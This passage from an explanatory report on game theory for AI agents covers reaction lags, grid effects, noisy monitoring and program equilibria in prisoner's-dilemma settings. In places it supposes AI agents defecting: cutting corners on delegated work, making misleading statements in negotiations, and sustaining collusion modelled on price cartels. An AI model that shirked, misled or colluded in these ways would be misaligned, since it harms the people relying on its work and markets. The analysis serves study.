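Patience can create a similar problem. *Limit Value in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Vanishing Stage Duration* (2024) gives an example of a zero-sum game in which the players receive public signals about a changing state. As the players become more patient, the value of the game converges if the step length goes to zero first, but not if the step length stays fixed.

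### Full cooperation, or almost anything?

Theorists who model time as continuous disagree about what agents will do. Simon and Stinchcombe repeatedly remove weakly dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. According to Friedman and Oprea, only full cooperation at all times survives this procedure in games like the prisoner's dilemma.

Cutoff strategies show why. With instant reaction, both agents stop cooperating at the earlier of their two cutoffs. If they cooperate for a share m of the minute, each earns 10m + 4(1 − m). An agent that raises its own cutoff can increase m but never reduce it, so cooperating to the end weakly dominates every earlier cutoff.

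On a grid, the same procedure leads to the opposite result. Stopping one step before the end earns 8/n more than cooperating to the end if the partner cooperates to the end, 4/n more if the partner also stops one step early, and the same if the partner stops sooner. We therefore remove cooperation to the end. Stopping two steps early then weakly dominates stopping one step early, and so on until only constant defection is left.

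The inertia approach in Bergin and MacLeod's *Continuous Time Repeated Games* (1993) leads to a different conclusion. According to Friedman and Oprea, it supports almost any path of play in the prisoner's dilemma that gives each agent an average payoff of at least y. The equilibria can even be renegotiation-proof, meaning that the agents would never jointly prefer to call off a punishment.

These results are compatible, because Bergin and MacLeod describe all the equilibria and Simon and Stinchcombe choose among them. Pairs in Friedman and Oprea's laboratory experiment came close to full cooperation, which favours Simon and Stinchcombe's choice. Bergin and MacLeod's folk theorem is consistent with that result, but it would also have been consistent with little or no cooperation.

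Still, the argument for full cooperation is less secure than the cutoff example suggests. An agent's partner might use a more unusual strategy, such as cooperating only after the agent has defected, in which case the agent does better by defecting early. The argument must first rule out such strategies, and Friedman and Oprea only conjecture that repeated removal does so when the lag is negligible. Cutoff strategies also assume that the agents start out cooperating. The groups of four that couldn't chat never reached that point, and their low contributions fit the folk theorem better.

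### Racing to be first

A grid can also produce collisions, in which two agents move at once although each wanted to move alone. The standard example is from *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985). Two firms each decide when to adopt a technology whose cost falls over time. L (for leader) is the payoff from adopting first, F (for follower) from adopting second, and M from adopting together. Early on, F exceeds L because the technology is so expensive. After some time T₁, L exceeds F, and M is lower than both.

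The value of leading, L, keeps rising for a while after T₁, so a firm certain to lead would wait. But each firm wants to adopt just before the other, so the first adoption happens earlier, at T₁, where leading is worth no more than following.

Ordinary continuous-time strategies can't produce this result. A firm is willing to adopt at T₁ only if its rival would otherwise adopt immediately afterwards, which would require the rival to adopt at an infinite rate. Fudenberg and Tirole therefore let firms play infinitely many rounds at a single instant, as if on an infinitely fine grid, and adopt in each round with probability α.

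Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, proved that this device agrees with actual grids. Every grid has exactly one symmetric subgame perfect equilibrium, and it converges to Fudenberg and Tirole's solution whichever sequence of finer grids we choose. While L exceeds F, each firm's probability of adopting in a given step approaches

α = (L − F)/(L − M).

This value makes a firm indifferent between adopting and waiting. If it adopts, it gets L with probability 1 − α and M with probability α. If it waits at all, its rival adopts almost at once on a fine grid, so waiting is worth F. Setting (1 − α)L + αM equal to F gives the formula.

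Suppose L is 10, F is 8 and M is 3. Then α is 2/7. In any step, both firms adopt with probability 4/49, exactly one does with probability 20/49, and neither does with probability 25/49. At least one firm eventually adopts, and there is a one-in-six chance that both do so in that step. Each firm's expected payoff is 8, the same as if it had followed.

Shorter steps make the collision happen sooner but no less likely, because α doesn't depend on the step length. *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2014) describes such coordination failure as a general consequence of preemption. Firms that start before T₁ avoid it on a very fine grid, because L equals F at T₁ and α is therefore zero. Each then leads with probability one half. The risk is serious when an opportunity appears suddenly and leading is already worth more than following.

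In a simpler game, two players can each try to grab the same dollar. A player who grabs it alone gains 1, both lose 1 if they grab together, and a player who never grabs it gets nothing. The formula gives α = 1/2, so they collide in a third of all games. Rapsch explains why this equilibrium has no counterpart in standard continuous time. If both players were sure to grab at time zero, either would do better to hold back. If there is some chance that both are still waiting a moment later, either can do better by grabbing for certain before that moment, at a time when a collision is less likely. A grid removes this option. *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2015) points out that a player on a grid can't avoid a likely collision by moving just after it, because players can't move between steps.

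Whether a model should include collisions depends on the system. A platform that handles requests one at a time, and cancels the second once the first has succeeded, never has two winners. But if each request takes effect even when another has already succeeded, two agents that move within one reaction lag of each other can collide even without a grid, because neither can see the other's move in time.

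Steg also found equilibria in which the firms take turns. For example, one firm would adopt at any odd-numbered step and the other at any even-numbered step. They never adopt at the same step, but which firm leads at a given time depends on the grid and on whose turn comes first. With the payoffs above, adding a single step can swap which firm gets 10 and which gets 8, so these equilibria need not converge as the grid gets finer.

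In continuous time, firms can wait and adopt together at a late date if that pays more than leading at any earlier one. On a grid, an exact equilibrium can't approximate this, but Steg notes that ε-equilibria can, with ε falling to zero as the steps shrink. The same pattern appears in the prisoner's dilemma and in Calford and Oprea's market-entry game, where people entered immediately on a coarse grid and waited when the clock froze.

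### Switching too fast to have a limit

In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. One earns 1 if they match and loses 1 if they don't, and the other's payoffs are the reverse. If they play repeatedly on a grid, in the only equilibrium outcome both choose at random, with equal odds, in every step. As with the agents that matched and mismatched each other, their actions don't approach any ordinary path as the steps get shorter.

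Their average payoffs do converge as the number of steps, n, grows. An agent's average over the minute has an expected value of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.13 with 60 steps and 0.013 with 6,000. A grid can therefore give reliable estimates of payoffs even when it doesn't determine what agents are doing at a particular moment. Stinchcombe interprets the limit as a mixture of actions, which here means half heads and half tails at every instant.

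The same thing can happen with a single agent. In another of Stinchcombe's examples, an agent is rewarded for moving fast, up to a speed limit, and penalized for distance from its starting point. On a grid, it does best by moving back and forth in alternate steps. It earns 0.995 with ten steps and 0.99995 with a hundred. Every finer grid allows a higher payoff, but no continuous path earns 1, because the agent would have to keep moving without ever leaving its starting point.

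A modeller can ensure that the limit is an ordinary path by allowing only finitely many switches, penalizing each switch, or requiring inertia. But these restrictions also change the agents' incentives. For example, in matching pennies, an agent that must show heads for a full second will lose for most of that second against an opponent that can respond in a tenth of a second.

### Who moves when

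A grid must also specify who can act at each step. Many models let everyone move at once, which can create equilibria that wouldn't otherwise exist. *An "Anti-Folk Theorem" for a Class of Asynchronously Repeated Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 1995) showed that in some types of games, the folk theorem's many equilibria exist only because players move in perfect synchrony.

Suppose two agents each choose between technical standards A and B. Each earns 2 a minute if both use A, 1 if both use B and nothing if they differ. If they always move at the same time, both can remain stuck with B, because an agent that switches alone earns nothing. If they instead take turns in one-second steps, an agent that switches to A can't switch back before its partner moves, and the partner then earns 2 a minute by following and nothing by staying. The switch costs the first agent a second's worth of income from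 B but raises its income by 1 a minute once the partner follows, so it recovers the cost within another second. Staying with B is therefore no longer an equilibrium unless the interaction is about to end.

Here, an agent that can't move for a second is committed to its choice, and its partner can rely on that. This doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. If an agent locks itself into cooperation for one step, its partner gets a payoff of 18 by defecting and only 10 by cooperating, so constant defection remains an equilibrium.

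In the revision games of Kamada and Kandori (2020), agents can revise their planned actions only at random moments before a deadline, and only the actions in place at the deadline count. With the two actions of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation unravels. Suppose that each agent gets a chance to revise once a second on average. A tenth of a second before the deadline, the other agent has less than a 10% chance of another revision. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by at least 4 and can raise it by at most about 1.7 on average by influencing that revision, so defecting is better. Knowing this, agents also defect slightly earlier, and so on. But if agents can adjust their actions gradually, as firms adjust prices, they can sustain some cooperation by starting out cooperative and moving towards the one-shot equilibrium as the deadline approaches.

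In many other games, move order hardly matters once the steps are short. Doraszelski and Escobar (2019), in *Protocol invariance and the timing of decisions in dynamic games*, proved this for games that meet three conditions. Each agent's action must contribute separately, at least approximately, to payoffs and to changes in the game's state. No action may change the state with certainty. Agents must use Markov strategies, which depend only on the current state.

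Suppose two firms invest in new capacity, and each investment succeeds at a random time, after an hour on average. If the firms alternate in one-minute steps, the firm whose turn it is knows that its rival's capacity won't change during that step. If they move simultaneously, the rival's capacity has a 1.7% chance of changing during the step. With one-second steps, that chance falls to 0.03%, which is too small to affect most decisions.

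The randomness is essential. In models where firms can upgrade their technology with certainty, theorists have predicted that one firm makes all the upgrades if firms move alternately, and that the firms keep overtaking each other if they move simultaneously. Doraszelski and Escobar show that this difference disappears when steps are short and upgrades can fail.

Doraszelski and Escobar's theorem is of little help in modelling conditional cooperation, because grim trigger depends on past defections and is not a Markov strategy unless the state records them. They also prove a partial converse. In the games they study, if agents have a finite memory and strict incentives to follow their strategies, their equilibrium payoffs can persist under every change of move order only if they are close to those of a Markov equilibrium. Cooperation that relies on remembering who defected may therefore depend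 on the order of moves even when the time steps are very short.

### Imitators on a board

Move order can also matter when agents don't calculate anything. In a spatial version of the prisoner's dilemma, each cell on a board plays against its neighbours and then copies the most successful cell nearby. If all cells update at the same moment, cooperators and defectors can coexist indefinitely. When Huberman and Glance (1993) let the cells update at different times in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, a single initial defector was enough for defection to take over. Friedman and Oprea conclude from this result that simultaneous moves at fixed intervals can artificially boost cooperation.

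The researchers who proposed the spatial model replied with new simulations in continuous time. They also placed the cells at random positions and made success partly a matter of chance. Cooperators and defectors still coexisted over a wide range of payoffs, so asynchronous updating doesn't generally destroy cooperation.

Updating at different times can even help cooperation. In the snowdrift game, an agent does best to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. *Cooperation in structured populations*, part of the evolutionary games website EvoLudo, considers agents that each cooperate with some fixed probability. Playing only with neighbours promotes cooperation if these agents update at different times and inhibits it if they update together. When each agent always cooperates or always defects, EvoLudo reports no qualitative difference between the two updating schemes. Since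 updating at different times can help cooperation, hurt it or make no difference, a modeller has to run both versions to find out which.

### Checks for simulations of AI agents

Researchers who simulate AI agents in rounds should set the step length and the reaction lag separately. If agents always respond in the next round, halving the step also halves the lag, and cooperation may rise only because the agents react faster. To test whether the grid is fine enough, researchers must keep the lag constant in seconds while they shorten the step. An agent with a 10-second lag should respond after 10 one-second steps or 20 half-second steps. If the results still change when the step is halved, the original step was too long.

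Any other parameter defined per step also needs rescaling. A 1% chance that the interaction ends after each one-second step corresponds to about 0.5% for half-second steps. The exploration rate of learning agents is easier to overlook. An agent that tries a random action in 5% of steps has about a 5% chance of getting through a minute of one-second steps without exploring. With tenth-of-a-second steps, that chance is virtually zero. Against grim trigger, a finer grid would then destroy cooperation for a reason unrelated to continuous time.

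The method's precision matters for the same reason as ε. A learning algorithm that can't detect gains below 0.01 may sustain cooperation on a grid of 800 steps where an exact solver finds only defection. It is therefore worth comparing the smallest gain an agent can detect with what it could earn by defecting for a single step.

To check whether move order affects the result, researchers can run the same agents with simultaneous, alternating and randomly timed moves. They should also vary the rule for ties, because this detail of the code can change what the agents do as well as what happens when they collide. In the adoption game above, a collision gave each firm 3, and each adopted with probability 2/7 per step. *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* notes that modellers often avoid collisions by tossing a coin to decide who leads. A tie would then be worth 9 on average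 to each firm, more than the 8 from following, so both would try to adopt immediately.

Finally, the timing should come from measurements of the agents and the system they use. Some markets run in timed batches, so a grid with the same interval describes them correctly. Elsewhere, the lag often varies, as GPT-6 Sol's did in Epoch AI's test. A simulation with one-second steps could draw each delay from such measurements. If agents always responded in the next round instead, some would respond up to 17 times too fast. In a ten-minute interaction with the payoffs of the running example, Friedman and Oprea's formula for people predicts 99% cooperation with a lag of one second but 88% with a lag of 17.4 seconds, GPT-6 Sol's longest in that test.

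## What if agents observe each other only through noise?

Grim trigger requires an agent to know what its partner did. But the agent often sees only a consequence, such as a market price or a late delivery, and bad luck can produce the same consequence as a defection. Reacting faster still reduces the gain from each defection, but it also gives agents less evidence each time they decide whether to punish. If they punish on weak evidence, they will often end cooperation when nobody has defected.

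### Acting sooner and learning sooner

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) distinguished three changes that are easy to confuse: a lower interest rate, a shorter period during which agents' actions are fixed, and a shorter delay before agents receive accumulated information. When agents observe each other exactly, the three changes are equivalent, which is why the threshold for grim trigger depended only on rτ. With noise, a lower interest rate always makes more cooperation possible, but the other two changes reduce the cooperation possible if the rate is already low.

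To see why, suppose the interaction in the running example has no known end and breaks off with a risk of r per minute. Neither agent sees the other's actions, and both learn their earnings only at the end. They see the same public signals, but these don't show who defected, so the agents can only punish jointly, by switching to mutual defection and earning 4 a minute instead of 10.

Suppose first that the signals are alarms, such as customer complaints. They arrive at a rate of λ per minute while both agents cooperate and at a higher rate μ while one defects. Defecting gains 8 a minute and causes μ − λ extra alarms a minute, so each alarm must cost an agent 8/(μ − λ) in expected future earnings. Agents that never defect still face λ false alarms a minute. When they can react almost instantly, the most each can average is therefore

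10 − 8/(μ/λ − 1).

Cooperation is worthwhile only if this exceeds 4, so alarms must be more than 7/3 times as frequent under defection as under cooperation. The agents must also have enough to lose, since the worst an alarm can do is end cooperation permanently. This requires r to be at most 0.75(μ − λ) − λ.

If false alarms occur every ten minutes on average and a defector causes an alarm every minute, each agent averages 9.11. To sustain cooperation, the agents must expect to deal with each other for at least another 1.7 minutes. If they expect another ten minutes, they can use a shared random draw to end cooperation after 17% of alarms and ignore the rest. More patient agents can ignore more alarms, but they don't recover the missing 0.89, because they lose more when cooperation ends.

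### Why rare good news doesn't help

In the reverse case, the signals are good news, such as a new client, and arrive on average once a minute while both agents cooperate but only once every ten minutes while one defects. Agents can now punish only when no signal arrives. Over a tenth of a second, the chance of no signal is 99.83% if both cooperate and 99.98% if one defects, so the absence of a signal is almost no evidence of defection. Punishment frequent enough to deter defection would wipe out all the gains from cooperation, however patient the agents are.

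Longer intervals make silence more informative, and the benefit depends on what the agents can do in the meantime. The table gives the highest average payoff for each agent and, in brackets, how long they must expect to continue dealing with each other:

| Interval | Actions fixed for the whole interval | Actions free, signals reported at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 4 | 4 |
| 1 minute | 4.5 (29 minutes) | 4 |
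| 2 minutes | 8.4 (6 minutes) | 5.6 (42 minutes) |
| 5 minutes | 9.9 (14 minutes) | 8.2 (5 hours) |

Delayed reports work less well than fixed actions because an agent can defect for a few seconds and barely change the chance of an empty report. To deter this, the expected loss from punishment must be 8.9 per report, whatever the interval, so rarer reports spread that loss over more minutes. But an honest pair receives an empty five-minute report only 0.7% of the time, so the penalty for an empty report must be about 1,300. Only agents that expect hours of further cooperation have that much to lose.

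### Evidence that arrives smoothly

Many signals are readings that fluctuate all the time, rather than alarms or good news. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, studied two firms that secretly choose how much to produce and see only a noisy market price, which depends on their total output. They proved that as the time between decisions shrinks to zero, the firms' best attainable profit falls to the competitive level.

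The cause is a difference in scaling. If the interval is Δ, the gain from defecting for one interval is proportional to Δ. The noise in an average reading is proportional to 1/√Δ, so the shift that a defection causes, measured in standard deviations of the noise, is proportional to √Δ. Suppose one agent's defection shifts a one-minute average by three standard deviations, and the agents in the running example expect to continue for another hour. They end cooperation for good if a reading passes a cutoff, which they choose as well as possible:

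| Interval | Gain from one defection | Shift in standard deviations | Average time to a false alarm | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8 | 3.00 | 7 years | 10.0 |
| 10 seconds | 1.33 | 1.22 | 56 hours | 9.9 |
| 1 second | 0.13 | 0.39 | 75 minutes | 7.3 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.07 | 0.27 | no cutoff works | 4 |

Shortening the interval reduces the gain from defecting faster than it reduces the shift in the reading, but it also means more tests per minute, each of which can go wrong. At half a second, a strict cutoff makes punishment too rare to deter defection, while a looser one causes so many false alarms that the agents have little cooperation left to lose. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that if a test is just strong enough to deter defection, its chance of a false alarm shrinks at best roughly in proportion to √Δ. The number of tests per minute grows with 1/Δ, so false alarms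 per minute increase without limit as the interval shrinks.

Intervals longer than about 34 minutes also fail in this example, because grim trigger can't deter defection even with perfect observation. The best interval therefore lies in between. In a numerical example by Sannikov and Skrzypacz, sharing the monopoly profit would earn each firm 12.5% more than competing. If the firms can change output 100 times a year, they can gain at most 1.5%.

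*Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, by Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, tested this prediction in a laboratory game with noisy prices, varying how long players had to wait before changing output. Reacting quickly no longer helped them collude. This supports the theoretical claim that noise removes the advantage of speed, although the result is weaker than the predicted collapse.

### Which kinds of noise preserve cooperation?

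Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, compared different kinds of noise using a firm that deals with a stream of one-time customers. Their results carry over to joint punishment between two agents, because in both cases punishing one party can't reward another. Let p be the chance of punishment in one interval if the agent cooperates and q the chance if it defects. Some cooperation survives at short intervals if two conditions hold:

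- The ratio (q − p)/p stays above the gain from defecting divided by the benefit of cooperation, which is 8/6 in the running example.
- The difference q − p shrinks no faster than the interval, so that punishment still deters.

Applied to the running example with patient agents, their results give the following limits:

| Signal | Best average payoff as the interval shrinks |
|---|---|
| Rare alarms | 10 − 8/(μ/λ − 1), if μ/λ exceeds 7/3 |
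| Rare good news | 4 |
| Smooth noise, defection shifts only the average | 4 |
| Smooth noise, defection makes readings more variable | Close to 10 |
| Smooth noise, defection makes readings less variable | 10 − 8/(s − 1), if s exceeds 7/3 |

Here s is the standard deviation under cooperation divided by that under defection.

A change in variability is useful because agents can detect it even over short intervals. If defection doubles the standard deviation, readings more than three ordinary standard deviations from the average occur 13.4% of the time instead of 0.27%. This increase of about 50 times is almost the same whether the interval lasts an hour or a millisecond. If defection instead makes readings less variable, the suspicious ones lie close to the average, where honest agents also produce many readings.

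The collapse under smooth noise is therefore a special case, as Fudenberg and Levine emphasize. It happens only if defection leaves the variability exactly unchanged, and even a small increase can restore nearly full cooperation in the limit. At any actual interval, though, a small increase may help little, because agents must wait for very extreme readings before they can tell defection from bad luck.

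### Pooling the evidence

Smooth noise often consists of many small events, such as individual sales. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) asked in *Repeated Games with Frequent Signals* whether agents do better by judging each event or by judging a total. In one example, each event is no sale, a single sale or a double sale. Single sales make up three-quarters of events if the firm behaves well and half if it doesn't, and the rest are split equally between no sale and double sales. A result other than a single sale is then twice as likely after bad behaviour, which is too weak a signal to sustain cooperation with the running example's payoffs. If agents pool two events and punish only when both are double sales or both are no sale, the ratio rises to four and the best payoff is 7.3. Pooling three events raises the best payoff to 8.9.

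Pooling results into a total can also destroy evidence. Suppose single sales occur only when the firm misbehaves. A single sale then proves misbehavior, but a total of two sales over two events does not, because it could come from one double sale and one event with no sale. Keeping the full record and making decisions less often is safer. Fudenberg and Levine note that agents who see how often each result occurred, instead of only the total, can approach full cooperation whenever defection changes the variability of the results and enough events accumulate between decisions.

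These examples also show a limit of continuous-time models. Different kinds of small events can add up to the same smooth process, yet support different amounts of cooperation. If each event has only two possible results, cooperation collapses as the standard model predicts, but with three or more it may not.

Agents also can't just agree to look at the evidence less often. Sannikov and Skrzypacz consider two firms that plan to review prices after every second interval but see each price immediately. If the first price is high, a firm can safely overproduce in the second interval, because the two-interval average will probably still pass the review. If the first price is low, both firms must cut output to avoid a price war. Each firm therefore overproduces from the start, because it expects its rival to share in any cuts needed later. Delayed review works only if something prevents the agents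 from seeing or using the evidence early.

A cartel that produced lysine, an amino acid, used an arrangement of this kind. According to Sannikov and Skrzypacz, its members first tried to keep to a target price, but failed and blamed one another. They then had a trade association collect each company's sales every month, and any company that had exceeded its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold too little. The monthly totals averaged out the noise, and each company's figures showed whether it had cheated.

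### Punishing the right agent

False alarms do harm mainly because joint punishment lowers the agents' total payoff. If each agent has its own alarm, one can compensate the other instead. With the alarm rates from the first example, an agent pays its partner 8.9 whenever its own alarm goes off. An agent that defects then gains 8 a minute but pays 8 more in compensation. Two honest agents each pay and receive 0.89 a minute on average, so both still average 10. This scheme needs some way to enforce the payments. It also requires that agents be unable to trigger their partners' alarms, since they would gain from false ones.

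Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Informational Requirements for Cooperation*, derived a general limit. In any equilibrium, an agent's average gain from a deviation is at most

√(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance),

where δ is the weight on the next interval and detectability measures how much the deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. As the interval shrinks, detectability falls in proportion to it, but δ/(1 − δ) rises at the same rate. The limit therefore doesn't become any stricter relative to the gain. Sugaya and Wolitzky conclude that cooperation collapses in the good-news case because the agents share one signal and, more importantly, because the analysis allows only equilibria that always treat them alike.

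Smooth noise about joint output still makes cooperation difficult, because compensating one agent disturbs the other's incentives. *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2010) illustrates this with two business partners who each earn 2 if both work and nothing if neither does. If only one works, the worker loses 1 and the other earns 4. When the partners see only a smooth stream of joint revenue, their combined payoff can't exceed 3 at short intervals, because they can't keep both working. If they instead see occasional costly accidents, which become 13 times as frequent when one partner stops working, they can respond to each accident with a joint punishment that costs each partner 2/3 in future payoffs. They then earn about 1.83 each, or 3.67 together.

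A binding contract can also overcome smooth noise. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that firms can get arbitrarily close to the monopoly profit at any interval if they can commit to paying a third party unlimited sums after extreme prices. They would almost never have to pay. If the payments have a fixed limit, or firms can't pay more than they own, collusion again collapses as the interval shrinks.

### Exact logs and noisy signals among AI agents

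AI agents can observe each other without noise when the relevant action is recorded somewhere they can all see, such as a payment on a common ledger, a posted price, a call to another agent's software or a change to shared code. The earlier results about exact observation then apply, and quick reaction helps. But a shared record includes only the actions entered in it. ATPCO let airlines see each other's published fares, but a secret discount to a large customer would not have appeared there.

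Effort and quality are harder to observe. If one agent hires another to search a thousand documents, a missed document may mean that the agent cut corners or that the document was hard to recognize. A security breach or a failed test acts as a rare alarm, and an unexpected discovery acts as rare good news. Agents that share a server and see only how slow it is have the same problem as the lysine producers watching the market price, because the delay depends on everyone's combined use. Separate usage figures for each agent would remove that problem.

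Even a complete transcript of a negotiation can leave doubt about whether an agent defected, because someone still has to judge whether a statement was misleading. Suppose an automated monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest messages, independently of one another. Two agents that exchange ten messages a second and use grim trigger will stop cooperating after ten seconds on average, and agents twice as fast will stop after five. The platform could instead withhold the flags and release each agent's total once a day. At ten messages a second, an honest pair would accumulate about 8,640 flags a day, with a standard deviation of about 92, so even a rise in the flag rate from 1% to 1.1% would stand out. However, a defector could then go unpunished for a day.

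## Can agents commit by reading or simulating each other's code?

An agent that reads its partner's code can respond to a defection before it happens, because the code determines what the partner will do. If it only watches its partner, it can't respond until afterward, and noise may hide the defection. Reading code therefore helps where quick reaction fails, for example when a defector can seize a large sum at once. It also solves the farmer's dilemma if a program that nobody can alter makes the second mover's move, because the second mover then can't drop its copying rule.

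Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004. In a program game, each agent's owner submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither owner could do better by submitting a different program. The calculations below treat the running example as a single round.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

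Tennenholtz's program compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and otherwise defects. If both owners submit it, each earns 10. If one owner switches to a different program, the other owner's program defects and the owner who switched earns at most 4, so the original pair is a program equilibrium.

The same method supports many other outcomes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, restate Tennenholtz's folk theorem: agents can reach any payoffs that independent randomization can produce, as long as each gets at least what it can guarantee itself. In the running example, an equilibrium can have agent 1 defect a quarter of the time while agent 2 always cooperates. Each program checks that the other is exactly the agreed one and defects if it isn't. Two programs that always defect are also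 in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

In 2010, Kalai and colleagues extended the idea to commitment devices in general, including contracts and institutions as well as software. In their model, as described in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), each agent chooses a device whose action depends on which devices the others chose. The resulting commitment folk theorem works like Tennenholtz's. Each device plays its part in a target outcome if the other devices are the right ones, and otherwise punishes. The definitions are not circular because each device responds to the identity of the other devices, not to their actions.

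This makes cooperation fragile. If one programmer renames a variable or adds a space, two programs that behave identically will defect against each other, and both owners earn 4 instead of 10. Cooper and colleagues point out that this could easily happen if people from different communities each wrote their own version. Strangers would have to agree on the exact text in advance. A better program would cooperate with any program that cooperates with it, however that program is written.

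### When each program runs the other

A program can predict what another program will do by running it, but if each runs the other before choosing an action, neither ever chooses. Suppose program A runs program B to see how B treats A, then treats B the same way, and B does the same with A. A starts B, B starts a second copy of A, that copy starts another B, and so on, so no run ever finishes.

A time limit would stop the regress, but the outcome would then depend on what a program does when time runs out. If it defects, the innermost run defects, every other run copies it, and both agents defect. If it cooperates, an opponent can exploit it by stalling until just past the limit and then defecting.

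Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, notes that if two agents each share if and only if the other would share with it, both sharing and both refusing are logically consistent outcomes. Agents that copy each other's present action in continuous time face the same ambiguity.

### Proving that the other will cooperate

A program can also reason about another's code without running it. In 2014, Barasz and colleagues proposed FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because FairBot then cannot prove that a defector will cooperate.

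It is less clear what happens when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, which seems to require a proof that the other finds a proof, and so on. The solution comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955. If a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, write this as

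□(□P → P) → □P,

where □ means "it is provable that".

Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and P would be true. This implication can itself be proved from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem P is provable. Each program therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

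The theorem has a short proof, which uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P is true". Logicians have a standard method for building such self-referential sentences.

1. Suppose S is provable. The system can then also prove that S is provable, by checking the proof. Combining this with S gives a proof of P.
2. We assumed that if P is provable, then P is true. So if S is provable, P is true.
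3. Step 2 is exactly what S asserts, so we have proved S.
4. Since S is provable, step 2 now gives us P.

Two FairBots don't need identical code, since each needs only a proof about the other's behaviour. But the original version searches through infinitely many possible proofs, which no computer can do. Andrew Critch therefore proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. In a 2022 paper, Critch and colleagues applied it to DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which searches only for proofs of up to k characters. If k is large enough, two DupocBots cooperate. The Löbian argument includes the limit k but not the steps of the search, so it can be much shorter than k characters.

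*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other. The two programs must therefore choose opposite actions. DupocBot can't be exploited, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates. In the running example, DupocBot's owner earns 18 and CupodBot's earns nothing, because DupocBot defects by default and CupodBot cooperates by default.

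Limited searches can also fail to recognize a cooperator. In another of Duclaux and colleagues' examples, DupocBot faces a program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent is CupodBot. That search fails, so the program cooperates. But to prove that the program cooperates, DupocBot must prove that the search fails, and this proof may be longer than DupocBot's limit allows. Whether it fits depends on an open question in logic. If it doesn't fit, DupocBot defects against a program that cooperates with it.

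To see which programs would spread, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, including DupocBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect. Programs with higher payoffs became more common. Every randomly chosen starting population ended in full cooperation, though the share falls to 95.9% if the unresolved proofs fit within the limit. DupocBot appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium. But the payoffs favored cooperation more than those in the running example do. Exploiting a cooperator gained a program 1 and mutual defection lost it 2, compared with 8 and 6 here.

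The bigger obstacle is that these methods are hard to carry out in practice. Duclaux and colleagues determined each outcome by proving theorems about the programs, because running the searches would take far too long. Glass reports that in an open tournament in 2013, where programmers could enter arbitrary programs, attempts to analyse opponents' code failed so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played at random.

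### Cooperating outright some of the time

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a much simpler solution. The program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how its opponent would act against it and copies the result. (Here ε is a probability, not the tolerance of an ε-equilibrium.) When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but every run has a chance ε of cooperating without simulating anything, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last run cooperates, each earlier run copies that, and both programs cooperate.

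In the running example, an opponent that always defects earns 18 with probability ε and 4 otherwise, for an average of 4 + 14ε. This is no better than the 10 it could get by cooperating if

ε ≤ 3/7.

Deterring an occasional defector requires a smaller ε. Suppose the opponent defects with probability q, and its random choices in the simulation are independent of those in the real game. The ε-grounded program then defects with probability (1 − ε)q, and the opponent earns an average of

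10 + (10ε − 2)q − 4(1 − ε)q².

For small q, the last term hardly matters, so occasional defection pays unless 10ε is at most 2, or

ε ≤ 1/5.

Each time the opponent defects, it gains 8, but it also raises the chance that the ε-grounded program defects while the opponent is cooperating, in which case the opponent loses 10. The two defections usually don't coincide, so the opponent rarely suffers the larger loss, from 18 to 4. Any program that finishes running defects with some probability q, so the bound of 1/5 applies to all such programs.

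| ε | Payoff from always defecting | Most profitable q | Payoff at that q | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.7 | 0% | 10 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 8.2 | 18% | 10.1 | 3.3 |
| 3/7 | 10 | 50% | 10.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 75% | 11.1 | 2 |

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The chain of simulations resembles a repeated game in which another round follows with probability p = 1 − ε. The condition ε ≤ 3/7 is therefore equivalent to the familiar threshold p ≥ 4/7. The stricter condition corresponds to p ≥ 4/5, which tit for tat needs to deter a player from defecting once and then returning to cooperation.

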